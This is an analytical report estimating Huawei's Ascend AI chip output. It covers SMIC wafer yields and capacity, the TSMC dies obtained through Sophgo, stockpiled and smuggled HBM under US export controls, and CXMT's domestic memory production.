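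In practice, defects often cluster. A scratch or a badly adjusted machine can ruin several neighbouring dies and leave the rest of the wafer clean. Large dies suffer less from clustered defects than from scattered ones, because several defects may land on the same die. Engineers allow for this with a modified formula:

*Y* = (1 + *A*δ ÷ α)^(−α)

A lower α means stronger clustering. With α = 2 and the same 70% yield for the phone chip, yield rises from 18% to 26% for a 665 mm² die and from 35% to 41% for a 400 mm² die. A wafer then produces about 2.7 times as many 950s as 910Cs, down from about 3.6 times.

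A defect doesn't always ruin a die. AI processors contain many copies of the same circuits, and designers often include spares. CSIS describes how Nvidia can blow tiny fuses on a die to switch off a faulty part, so the chip loses only some performance or a redundant component. A manufacturer that sells such dies will have a higher usable yield than the Poisson formula predicts.

Defect density also changes over time. Engineers learn from the wafers they process, so higher output usually improves yield, but CSIS's sources say a shortage of inspection and measurement tools has held SMIC back. Shilov's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* attributes an increase in equipment failures and defective chips to foreign suppliers' reluctance to service machines in China. SMIC's ongoing switch to Chinese-made tools and parts has also made its production lines less stable, according to TrendForce's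 *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025).

### What the reported yields measure

The published figures for SMIC come from unnamed industry sources, bank analysts and, in one case, a social media account, and most are reported second-hand. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) relayed an estimate from the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* summarised a *Financial Times* report. Two Tom's Hardware articles also relied on others' figures: *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* repeated a Bloomberg figure for Cambricon, and *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield* quoted an analyst at the investment bank Nomura. The highest figure comes from a tipster cited by Wccftech.

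| Source | Date | Process | Die | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomura, via Tom's Hardware | 2023 | 7 nm-class | Phone processors, from the context | About 50% |
| ChosunBiz, via TrendForce | June 2024 | 7 nm-class | Ascend 910B | About 20% |
| *Financial Times*, via Tsai and Li | February 2025 | N+2 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% |
| CSIS | Early 2025 | N+2 | Ascend 910B | About 20% fully functional |
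| CSIS | Early 2025 | 7 nm-class | Phone processors | 50–70% |
| Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 2025 | 7 nm-class | Ascend 910B | 30% in 2025; 70% forecast by 2027 |
| Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware | Late 2025 | N+2 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% |
| TrendForce | December 2025 | N+3 and N+4 | Not specified | About 20% |
| Tipster, via Wccftech | 2025 | 5 nm-class | Not specified | 60–70% |

Die size explains much of the spread in yield estimates. A 20% yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.24 defects per cm², and at that density a 137 mm² phone chip would yield 72%, just above CSIS's range for phone processors. Nomura's 50% is harder to reconcile with that density. SMIC's 2023 phone chip, the Kirin 9000S, measured about 107 mm², and a process with a 50% yield on that chip would yield about 1% on a 910B die. Either Nomura's estimate was too low or SMIC improved very quickly before ChosunBiz's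 report the following year.

The most important disagreement is between the *Financial Times*' 40% yield and CSIS's 20%, because the higher figure would double the supply of Ascend dies from the same wafers. CSIS's industry sources rejected the 40% figure, and CSIS suggests that it may include dies that work with reduced performance. This is plausible, because if 20% of dies have no defects, the Poisson distribution implies that another 32% have exactly one. Salvaging about six in ten of those would raise the usable yield to 40% without improving the process. The newspaper's figure also refers to the 910C, a package of two dies, so it may not be a die yield.

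Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70% yield by 2027 seems optimistic. It would require about 0.05 defects per cm² on a 665 mm² die, half the density that Nvidia's yield implies for TSMC in 2020. The tipster's 60–70% has even less support, since another leaker with a source in China said it was made up. The evidence best supports a yield of 20% to 30% for fully working 910B dies in 2024 and 2025. A 40% yield makes sense only if Huawei can use many of the partly disabled dies, and CSIS says Huawei's customers have little interest in them.

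### Which process the Ascend 950 uses

The worked example takes its defect density from the Kirin 9020, which SMIC makes on N+2, but the 950 may use a different process. Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* both say the 950 uses N+3. But TrendForce wrote in December 2025 that Huawei and its Chinese competitors relied on N+2 for their high-end chips, because N+3 and N+4 need so much multipatterning that their yields are stuck at around 20%. In April 2025, TrendForce had relayed doubts about N+3 yields for Huawei's next AI chip, then rumoured to be called the Ascend 920.

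Both accounts could be right if Huawei moved its AI chips to N+3 only with the 950PR, which came out after TrendForce's December article. The Kirin 9030 shows that SMIC can make N+3 chips for a flagship phone, but its die is only about 140 mm². Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 is less mature than TSMC's comparable process and needs far more aggressive multipatterning.

TrendForce doesn't specify which die its 20% yield applies to, and the estimate for the 950 depends heavily on that die's size. If the figure were for a 140 mm² phone chip, a 400 mm² die would yield about 1%. Huawei's reported target of 750,000 950PRs in 2026 would then take about 87,000 wafers a month, more than even the highest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. If the 20% is for a die the size of the 950's, each wafer supplies enough dies for about 14 chips, still twice as many as for the 910C in the worked example, and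 the target needs roughly 4,400 wafers a month before packaging losses.

TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) cites a separate report that SMIC's 5 nm-class yield was a third of TSMC's. But the same report predicted that Huawei would use that process for the 910C, which actually uses N+2, so it is weak evidence about the newer processes.

### How analysts guess the allocation

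In the worked example, a wafer yields either 321 good phone processors or enough dies for seven 910Cs, so each 910C displaces about 45 of Huawei's phone processors. Patel and colleagues argue that this is why a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend in 2025. The 950 is a much more attractive use of wafers because each one displaces only about 13.

Phone sales give a rough idea of how many of SMIC's wafers are left for Ascend chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's phone shipments in the tens of millions. If Huawei needed 40 million phone processors a year, at 321 per wafer, it would use about 10,400 wafers a month. That is less than a quarter of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, but more than half of the output that Nikkei Asia's sources describe. Huawei also needs 7 nm-class chips for laptops, servers and telecommunications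 equipment. Patel and colleagues believe it still gets some server processors and network chips from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for Ascend.

Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers of AI chips a month in 2025, mostly Ascends, and 18,000 at best by 2027. Those are 16% and 23% of SMIC's capacity, using Patel and colleagues' figures. Patel and colleagues don't give a single figure for the share of capacity allocated to AI chips, but the output in their baseline forecast would require at most 20,000 wafers a month.

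Even with a reliable count of Ascend dies, an analyst could not tell what share of SMIC's wafers was allocated to them. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could make as many as 1.2 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. At 45,000 wafers a month and 80 dies per wafer, SMIC could print 10.8 million such dies in a quarter, so about 11% of its capacity would have to become good Ascend dies. A 56% allocation with a 20% yield gives that result, as does a 28% allocation with a 40% yield. An analyst who assumes too low a yield can get the right number of dies by assuming too high an allocation, but will then misjudge how much more SMIC could make.

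Some published figures look wrong when checked with the same multiplication. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of Ascend dies per month, but that many wafers would produce only 1.6 million 910B dies even at a perfect yield. Tom's Hardware gives the output as several million chips a year, which is much more plausible. Tom's Hardware also reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that half of SMIC's capacity could produce more than 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 at a yield below 50%. If SMIC's total capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, that would require a yield of nearly 70%.

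Huawei's competitors want the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, though TrendForce doubts it can get enough N+2 wafers. JP Morgan expects Cambricon's supply of dies to grow from 25,000–30,000 in 2025 to 300,000–350,000 in 2026, while Huawei's grows from 600,000–650,000 to 800,000–850,000. Cambricon's share of the two companies' combined total would rise from about 4% to 28%.

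How much this would hurt Huawei depends on SMIC's true capacity. At a 20% yield, Cambricon's 350,000 dies would take about 1,900 wafers a month. That is over a quarter of the AI wafers in Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate, but about 4% of Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. Huawei may also be able to use its influence over SMIC to protect its share.

JP Morgan's figures also need care because they are in "700 mm²-equivalent" dies, a measure of silicon area. Huawei's 800,000 to 850,000 equivalents in 2026 contain about as much processor silicon as 700,000 to 740,000 Ascend 950s. An analyst who mistook the equivalents for 950 dies and halved the figure to get chips would get little more than half that number.

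SMIC's own statements help very little. In November 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company had adjusted its capacity allocation because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than overall demand (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). But the AI-related products he mentioned were power-management-type chips, specialty memory and controllers, not AI processors. SMIC has also been raising wafer prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). That suggests customers are competing for capacity in general, but it doesn't show how much of the advanced capacity Huawei gets.

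### Production time

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about six months to process an Ascend wafer, and that packaging and module assembly take another two. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a 7 nm-class wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, so its equivalent total is four to five months. Tom's Hardware compares SMIC's eight months with about three at TSMC, but the TSMC figure leaves out advanced packaging.

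SMIC's reliance on multipatterning doesn't fully explain the difference, because TSMC's original 7 nm process also worked without extreme-ultraviolet machines and was much faster. Tom's Hardware suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better scanners or a less efficient factory. Since China has far more scanners than its advanced lines need, queues at etching and inspection machines seem at least as likely a cause. The delay may also slow improvements in yield, because engineers have to wait longer to see how an early process change affects the finished dies.

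With an eight-month cycle, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. CSIS reported advanced capacity of 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2025, and Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 at the end of that year and 60,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rose steadily between those points, wafer starts for the chips finished in 2026 would average about 40,000 a month. Multiplying the year-end figure of 60,000 by twelve would overstate the supply by half.

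Delays also differ by input. With Epoch AI's five-month lag for memory, an Ascend completed in December would contain memory from wafers started in July and processor dies from wafers started in April. JP Morgan counts die production at the wafer stage in its estimates, so some of its 2026 dies belong in chips completed in 2027.

The release of the Ascend 960DT has been moved up to the first quarter of 2027, which adds to the overlap. If production takes eight months, SMIC had to start the first wafers for it between about May and July 2026. Epoch AI puts both the 950 and the 960 on N+3, so the 960 would have been using wafers in mid-2026 that could otherwise have gone to the 950.

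## Stockpiled and smuggled foreign components

SMIC was not Huawei's only source of Ascend dies in 2025. Huawei also held a large inventory of dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan, and millions of HBM stacks, mostly from South Korea. An inventory like this is a stock, a quantity on hand at a given moment. SMIC's production is a flow, a quantity that arrives every month. Simple bookkeeping connects the two:

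stock at year end = stock at the start + arrivals during the year − use during the year

A factory that makes 500,000 good dies in one year can usually make at least as many the next, but a company that takes 500,000 dies out of storage has that many fewer left. Both add the same number of chips to the year's total, so the total alone is a poor guide to the following year's output.

Patel and colleagues put Ascend shipments at 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The same growth rate would give nearly 1.3 million in 2026. But they expected that, without smuggled memory, Huawei would have enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs that year, because the foreign stacks would be gone. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million units for 2026, which is close to the trend only by coincidence, because half of those units are 950PRs, which use a different kind of memory.

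### The die bank

In October 2024 Reuters reported that TechInsights had taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC, barred since 2020 from making chips for Huawei, alerted the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. Sources told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in the 910B (The Edge Malaysia, 2024).

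Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC an investigation report to prove it. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, which could be true even if the dies reached Huawei, because TSMC's customer was Sophgo. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official told the *New York Times* that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

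Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million. CSIS's figure of more than 2 million is a minimum, so it is consistent with the other two.

Huawei's reported spending allows a rough check of the die count. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, another SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies need at least 36,000 wafers, so the average price was at most about $13,800. If only 48% of the dies worked, as TSMC's 2020 defect density implies for a die of this size, Huawei would have needed about 75,000 wafers at $6,600 each. Both prices are well below the $20,000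 that Epoch AI assumes for a 3 nm wafer, as expected for an older process.

The $500 million figure is also consistent with the $1 billion fine that Reuters' sources said TSMC might face. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine implies at least $500 million of sales. But the SemiAnalysis article came out eight days after the Reuters report and mentions the fine, so its figure may not be independent.

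### The US response

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips made at 7 nm or more advanced nodes to China if they could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department's export-control agency put Sophgo and 15 other companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. One reason was that they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei", according to the official notice quoted in WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

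The agency issued its foundry due-diligence rule at the same time. The rule presumes that an advanced processor die is a restricted AI chip unless there is evidence to the contrary. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) sets out three ways to provide it:

- A chip designer that the US has approved or authorised can attest that the chip's performance is below the limit.
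- The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and verify the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company can verify the number of transistors.

The basic limit for a foundry that does its own packaging is 30 billion transistors per package, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A transistor count is useful because the foundry can check it without relying on the customer's description of the chip.

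By April 2025 the department had taken no public action against TSMC. In a letter that December, the chairman of the House China Select Committee (2025) praised the department for holding TSMC accountable for nearly three million chips. The letter cites the April Reuters report, so it isn't new evidence of a penalty or of the number of dies. The chairman also wrote that China would "now" have to rely on its own factories for the 910C. But TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo 14 months before the letter, and Huawei had spent much of that time building 910Cs from its stock.

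### When the TSMC dies ran out

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Their shipment figures provide a check on this. The 2025 total was 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 other units. If the others were all 910Bs, the year's chips contained 1.46 million dies. The 2024 total adds 507,000 dies if those chips were all 910Bs, although a few were probably 910Cs. That makes 1.97 million dies in working chips. If 80% of packages worked, the total including dies lost in packaging is about 2.46 million.

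About 440,000 of the 2.9 million TSMC dies would then have been left at the end of 2025 if SMIC had supplied none, and more if it had supplied any. Huawei could therefore plausibly have used up the TSMC dies in the first half of 2026, but it may have kept some for longer because it had no memory to package with them. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its foreign stockpile during 2026.

An analyst who overestimates the die bank will underestimate how much SMIC has already produced. If TSMC made only 2 million dies, the bank would have run out during 2025, and SMIC would have had to supply at least 460,000 dies to account for the same shipments.

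All of this assumes that no new TSMC dies arrived after late 2024. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but they could not verify it.

### The memory stockpile

The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect that day but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the memory provisions. From then on, anyone sending HBM to China needed a licence, which the agency would normally refuse if the recipient was a Chinese company.

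Huawei had been buying its HBM from the three companies that dominate the world market, SK Hynix, Micron and "most notably" Samsung, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. It also had plenty of warning, because Bloomberg reported the planned controls in August, about four months before they took effect.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the four weeks between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Other suppliers and routes bring their total to 13 million. They describe the controls as covering anything "more advanced than HBM2E", an older generation of HBM. That appears to be wrong, because the government said all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the rule's threshold, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing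 Equipment Controls*. Epoch AI believes the Samsung stockpile was mostly HBM2E. If the rule had exempted HBM2E, Samsung could have kept selling it and Huawei would have had little reason to hoard it.

Analysts can estimate purchases like these from customs data or company accounts by dividing the rise in a supplier's sales to China above the normal level by the price of a stack. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled memory costs $15 per GB, so a 16 GB stack would cost $240. At that price, Samsung's 7 million stacks would have been worth about $1.7 billion, and all 13 million about $3.1 billion. An increase of $1.7 billion in one month should be noticeable in South Korea's exports, although changes in the price or volume of other memory could hide part of it.

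Trade data from 2025 onwards are harder to interpret because some HBM can still enter China legally without becoming available to Huawei. An exception in the memory rule lets American and allied companies send some types of HBM to packaging plants in China. If the plant isn't American or allied-owned, it must return the finished packages to the exporter, which must check that they contain as many stacks as it sent.

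Patel and colleagues credit the 13 million figure to their own research, not to Samsung or Huawei. CSIS's industry sources said Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a full year of its planned production, mostly bought from Samsung before the December controls and possibly through shell companies. At eight stacks per chip, a year's production of 800,000 910Cs would need 8 million stacks if 80% of packages worked. That is compatible with a stockpile of 13 million but doesn't confirm it.

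### How much memory was left for 2026

Epoch AI uses the 13 million figure to estimate how many more 910Cs the stockpile could support. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and other Chinese companies the rest. It then subtracts the memory that Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, assuming that 80% of packages worked.

| Step | Calculation | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 13 million × 80% | 10.4 million |
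| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 80% | −1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 80% | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

Patel and colleagues, by contrast, get 1.6 million 910Cs by dividing 13 million stacks by eight, which assumes that every package works. At an 80% packaging yield, the same stacks would make 1.3 million 910Cs, and Huawei's share of the stacks would make 1.04 million. Epoch AI's account gives 890,000 910Cs over the whole period, plus the 300,000 910Bs.

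SemiAnalysis's April article makes the same omission for processor dies. It says TSMC's 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which uses up every die. CSIS's sources said only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would reduce the 1.05 million to about 790,000. SemiAnalysis's figures are therefore useful as upper limits rather than as forecasts of finished chips.

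Epoch AI's remainder is uncertain because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | 910Cs from the remaining stacks |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Chinese companies bought 10% fewer stacks | 176,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| Huawei got all of the stacks | 540,000 |
| 75% of packages worked | 215,000 |

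Huawei's share of the stacks affects the estimate most, and the sources are inconsistent about it. SemiAnalysis's April article says Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks, while its September article says China procured them. Epoch AI assumes an 80% share for Huawei in its calculation but attributes all 13 million to Huawei elsewhere in the same study.

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei started 2026 with 2.8 million stacks. Much of the gap could come from the chips Huawei made in 2024, because Epoch AI subtracts only the stacks used in those made late that year. If all 507,000 units that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 were 910Bs and drew on the same 13 million stacks, their shipment figures would imply that Huawei had used 9.8 million stacks by the end of 2025. That would have left about 600,000 of Huawei's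 10.4 million, enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs.

Most of the leftover memory also fits only one product, the 910C. Each of the 950DT's four memory positions needs a stack of at least 24 GB, while the stockpiled stacks hold 16 GB and are too slow, so Epoch AI assigns all of them to the 910C. Each 910C also needs two of the older, larger processor dies, which Huawei has to take from what remains of the die bank or get from SMIC.

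### Estimating smuggled memory

Some foreign HBM continued to reach China after the controls took effect. The main public evidence is the monthly sales figures of two companies, CoAsia and Faraday. SemiAnalysis's April article describes CoAsia as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China and Faraday as a chip-design company that bought memory from CoAsia. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in early 2025, just after the controls took effect, and the article attributes the rise to HBM bound for China. It described the shipments as technically legal, though SemiAnalysis later called them smuggling.

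Epoch AI turns the revenue into an amount of memory:

smuggled memory in GB = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ price per GB

Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per GB and that 80% of the smuggled memory went to Huawei. It estimates that the memory smuggled in 2025 was enough for about 150,000 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei used this memory in 2025 and saved an equivalent amount of its stockpile for 2026. This leaves the estimate of Huawei's 2025 output unchanged but raises the number of 910Cs it could build in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory could support another 80,000 chips in 2026, which would be 950DTs.

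150,000 910Cs contain 19.2 million GB of memory. Allowing for failed packages and the 20% that went to other companies, the total would be about 30 million GB, or $450 million of unusual revenue at $15 per GB. The same revenue would account for 75,000 chips if the true price was $30 per GB, or 300,000 if it was $7.50.

A distributor's revenue can also rise because it sells more of other products or because memory prices go up. If CoAsia sold the memory to Faraday and Faraday resold it, adding the two companies' revenue increases together would count the same stacks twice. On the other hand, the method misses any HBM that reached China through other companies.

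The type of memory is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E, newer generations that are fast enough for the 950DT. But SemiAnalysis reported in its April article that CoAsia was shipping HBM2E. If that was still true in 2026, the memory could not go into 950DTs, and the amount Epoch AI estimates for that year would be enough for about 60,000 910Cs instead of 80,000 950DTs.

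It isn't clear how long the trade lasted. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal. They believed this route had closed after they exposed it, but said there could be other routes. Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative" and says to treat it as a scenario. Leaving out smuggled memory would lower its estimate for 2026 from 1.5 million units to about 1.27 million.

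## Memory made in China and substitutes for it

Foreign HBM could cover only part of Huawei's needs in 2026, so the rest has to come from Chinese factories. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has three factories with a combined capacity of about 300,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026). Almost all of those wafers become ordinary DRAM. Estimates of China's HBM output therefore depend on how many wafers CXMT moves to HBM and how many working stacks it gets from them. Huawei has also reduced its need for HBM by designing the Ascend 950PR around slower memory.

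### How analysts estimate HBM output

To make HBM, CXMT etches vertical holes through DRAM dies and fills them with metal to carry data up and down the stack. It then stacks the dies on a base die, which passes signals between the stack and the processor. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) says CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's bonding method, which joins all the layers at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. The method is fast and carries heat away well, but the thin dies tend to warp.

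The number of stacks follows from five inputs:

stacks = HBM wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

Die yield is the share of DRAM dies that work before stacking, and stacking yield is the share of stacks that work afterwards. The formula assumes there are enough base dies.

Outsiders can infer the number of dies per stack from a finished product, and Huawei's specifications suggest eight for the smaller version of the Ascend 950DT. The other four inputs are estimates. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) model a die yield of 35% and a stacking yield of 70% for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, or about 25% overall. CXMT hasn't published the size of its HBM dies, so the example below assumes 110 mm².

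| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers | 10,000 | Round number for illustration |
| Dies per wafer | 579 | Geometry, with an assumed die area of 110 mm² |
| Die yield | 35% | Wang and colleagues' model |
| Dies per stack | 8 | Product design |
| Stacking yield | 70% | Wang and colleagues' model |
| Result | 177,000 stacks | About 18 per wafer |

In Wang and colleagues' figures, the DRAM dies account for more of CXMT's losses than stacking does, although they call stacking the major obstacle. HBM dies are larger than ordinary memory dies and must meet stricter requirements. In a mature factory, 85–90% of the dies made with the same generation of DRAM process work.

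In October 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that 20–30% of the chips CXMT makes for HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). If those figures refer to finished stacks, they agree with the model. If they refer to dies before stacking, a 70% stacking yield would reduce CXMT's overall yield to 14–21%. At SK Hynix's yield, the wafer in the example would produce about 51 stacks instead of 18.

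Taller stacks are harder to make. If each of the eight layers has the same chance of bonding successfully, a 70% stacking yield means a yield of about 95.6% per layer. Twelve layers at that rate would give a stacking yield of 59%. Each stack would also use 50% more dies. Together, the lower yield and the extra dies would reduce the wafer's output from 18 stacks to about 10. That may be why Huawei offers the 96 GB version of the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

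CXMT's accounts are a rare check on these estimates. Its revenue in 2025 was about $8.6 billion, and Wang and colleagues calculate from its filings that roughly 99% came from DDR and LPDDR, the ordinary memory used in computers and phones. HBM therefore brought in no more than about $86 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $240 per stack, CXMT sold at most about 360,000 stacks. That would be enough for 36,000 Ascend 910Cs if 80% of packages worked.

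### Forecasts of CXMT's output in 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, a forecast they described as somewhat conservative. They assumed that CXMT would need time to improve yields and to convert ordinary DRAM lines, because it had not yet installed the tools for the conversion.

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, gave a median forecast of about 7 million stacks, with an 80% chance that the true number would fall between 2.5 million and 18.6 million. The median is 2.8 times the low end, and the high end is 2.7 times the median. Forecasts that multiply several uncertain inputs, such as the number of wafers and the yields, typically have nearly equal ratios like these because errors in the inputs compound.

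Running the formula backwards gives the number of wafers needed to meet each forecast. The table uses the die size from the worked example and two overall yields.

| Stacks made in 2026 | HBM wafers per month at a 25% yield | At a 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million (Patel and colleagues) | 9,400 | 4,600 |
| 2.5 million (Grunewald, low end) | 12,000 | 5,800 |
| 7 million (Grunewald, median) | 33,000 | 16,000 |
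| 18.6 million (Grunewald, high end) | 87,000 | 43,000 |

Later evidence favours the lower half of Grunewald's range. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues used CXMT's filings to estimate that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expected this to rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Unless yields were much better than the model assumes, making 7 million stacks in 2026 would take an average of 33,000 wafers a month. On Wang and colleagues' forecast, CXMT would only approach 30,000 in December.

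Analysts can get very different stack totals from the same wafer series. At 18 stacks per wafer, running 30,000 wafers a month for all of 2026 would produce 6.4 million stacks. If capacity instead rises steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 over the year, the total is 3.7 million. Some of those stacks will be too late for chips finished in 2026. With Epoch AI's five-month lag, only wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026 count, and they would produce 1.9 million stacks, close to Patel and colleagues' original forecast. Part of the gap between the forecasts of 2 million and 7 million could therefore come from differences in what they count.

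### Huawei's share and XMC

CXMT also sells to Huawei's competitors. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba increase production of their own AI chips. In August 2026 The Information reported that Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, were already testing CXMT's HBM3E with their processors, according to The Investor.

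XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, may supply Huawei too. Zuhair's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* describes XMC as a subsidiary of YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, and says Huawei was working with XMC to start HBM production by 2026. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that YMTC is also developing the vertical connections needed for HBM.

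The next table combines Wang and colleagues' wafer series with Epoch AI's assumptions. It assumes that capacity starts at zero at the beginning of 2025 and rises steadily between the year-end figures.

| Year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year end | CXMT wafers used in that year's finished chips | Huawei's share | Wafers for Huawei, including XMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 106,000 | 75% | 90,000 |
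| 2027 | 55,000 | 385,000 | 70% | 308,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 726,000 | 65% | 544,000 |

Huawei's supply grows sixfold in two years even though its share falls. Epoch AI expects domestic HBM to support 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. At four stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, these need 1.2 million stacks, of which XMC would supply about 140,000. Raising or lowering Huawei's share of CXMT's output by ten percentage points would change the chip total by about 28,000.

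Epoch AI's estimate implies about 13 stacks per wafer, compared with 18 in the worked example. Die size could explain the difference. The 24 GB stacks in the smaller 950DT match the standard capacity of eight-layer HBM3E, according to Notebookcheck. Eight-layer HBM3, the product whose yields Wang and colleagues model, usually holds 16 GB. Fitting 50% more data on each die generally requires a larger die or a denser process. If each die were 140 mm², a wafer would hold about 450 dies and produce 14 stacks at the same yields, though yields would probably be lower.

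### The Ascend 950PR avoids the shortage

Patel and colleagues' forecast of Ascend output treated HBM as essential. They judged the alternatives, LPDDR and GDDR (the memory in graphics cards), too slow for leading language models or for running large-scale AI services. On 18 September 2025, ten days after the forecast came out, Huawei announced the 950PR with Huawei's own memory, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*.

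Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, is probably closer to LPDDR than to HBM, but suggests that CXMT may have designed a custom product between the two. If Huawei buys from only one supplier, neither company has much reason to follow an industry standard. Either way, the 950PR needs a separate memory calculation, because dividing China's HBM supply by the number of stacks per Ascend leaves out the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026.

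Ordinary DRAM for 750,000 950PRs would take up little of CXMT's capacity. At 128 GB per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would need 120 million GB. The HBM wafer in the worked example holds about 280 GB in working 16 GB stacks, and Wang and colleagues say CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary memory. On those figures, Huawei would need at most about 12,000 wafers a month, or 4% of CXMT's capacity. Other factors, such as the supply of processor dies, are more likely to limit production of the 950PR.

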